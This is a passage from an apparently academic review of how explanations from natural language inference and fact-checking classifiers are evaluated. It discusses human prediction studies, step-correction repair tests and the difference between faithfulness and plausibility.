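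*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also replaces the human reader with a trained network that has the same architecture as the classifier, which makes large tests practical. But Hase and colleagues found that networks and people were each better at predicting their own kind, by about 13 points on average. A network reader's score may therefore overstate what a person would learn.

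Two fact-checking studies tested natural logic proofs on people. In *ProoFVer* (2021), three people predicted the system's verdicts on each set of 24 claims, half shown with a proof and half with only the evidence. They were right 81.7% of the time with proofs and 69.4% with evidence alone. Almost all of the gain came from supported and refuted claims. When the verdict was "not enough info", the equivalent of neutral, accuracy was 66.7% with proofs and 65% without.

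*QA-NatVer* (2023) describes a newer system that builds its proofs using question answering. Six people made 120 judgements on 20 claims. They predicted the system's verdict correctly 90% of the time, compared with 76.9% for ProoFVer.

Both studies were small, and people predicted the verdict on the same claim that the proof explained. A natural logic proof determines its verdict, so anyone who understands the proof should be able to predict the verdict. The results therefore show that people without training in natural logic can usually follow the proofs once the symbols are in English, but not that the proofs help people predict verdicts on new claims. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by keeping explained examples separate from test examples.

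For other inspectable systems, the evidence from people is less direct. Evaluators judged XTE's justifications and rated MorphNLI's edits, but these evaluations measure the quality of the reasons, not whether readers can predict what the system will do. SLR-NLI's developers compared its spans with words people had highlighted in advance. Silva and colleagues argue that XTE is understandable because it names the specific relation between words, as the RTE judges wanted. The argument for the triplet classifier is also based mainly on its design.

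### Correcting a step and running the system again

A repair test checks whether users can act on the steps they see. A user finds a wrong step, corrects it and runs the system again. If the displayed steps are the reason for the verdict, the verdict should change to the one the corrected steps support.

The triplet classifier built by Boufouss and colleagues allows such a test. An early version of their instructions sometimes produced triplets that confused who performed an action with who was affected by it. Suppose this happened with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the classifier wrongly concluded that it entails "The doctor paid the actor". A user could correct the error by swapping the two nouns in the premise's triplets, and the label should then change to neutral. If the classifier still returned entailment, it would not be using the triplets' distinction between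 who paid and who was paid.

A fair test needs some precautions:

- The person correcting the steps shouldn't know the correct label, or they might keep editing until it appears.
- The test should include pairs with correct verdicts, to see whether people damage them by "correcting" steps that were right.
- Researchers should also change steps that have no bearing on the verdict. If relevant corrections changed 70% of verdicts and irrelevant ones changed 60%, the system would be unstable rather than responsive to its reasons.

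The result would mean different things for different systems. In SLR-NLI, a fixed rule computes the verdict from the flags, so correcting the only wrong flag must correct the verdict, unless the rule fails. The test would therefore mainly measure whether people can find the wrong flag. In JEDI, a user could mark a span that the system missed, but this wouldn't change a neutral verdict because the gate has already determined it. In the triplet classifier, a neural network computes the verdict, so a correct repair might have no effect. This is plausible for the ConceptNet facts, since removing all of them barely changed accuracy on SNLI.

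A successful repair shows that the verdict depends on the corrected step, but not that the step is the whole reason. Tests that insert words into the input have a similar limit.

### Should explanations agree with human reasons?

Hase and colleagues argue that explanations shouldn't be judged by their similarity to human ones, because similarity measures plausibility instead of faithfulness. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a pair neutral when people labelled it an entailment. An explanation of why the pair is an entailment would score higher than an accurate description of why the classifier chose neutral, because it would be closer to the human explanation.

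The same problem arises when a classifier gives the right verdict for a bad reason, such as relying on the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis. People would rightly object to an explanation that cited only that word, but the fault is in the classifier. Training the system to write explanations that people prefer could hide the fault without correcting it.

The reasons people give are still useful for judging whether a verdict is justified. A fact-checker needs to know both how a system reached its verdict and whether that reasoning is sound. When there is good evidence that an explanation is faithful, people's disagreement with it tells us about the system's reasoning. XTE reached its verdict by following a path from "assistant" to "work", so when evaluators rejected the path, they had found a fault in the system's reasoning. If a language model had written the same justification after choosing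 its label, rejecting it would have shown only that the justification was poor.

The comparison should also allow for reasonable disagreement. For the woman with headphones, an explanation should make clear whether the system assumes she is listening to music. A user who doesn't share that assumption can then reject the verdict, even if the explanation is faithful and some people would have given the same reason.
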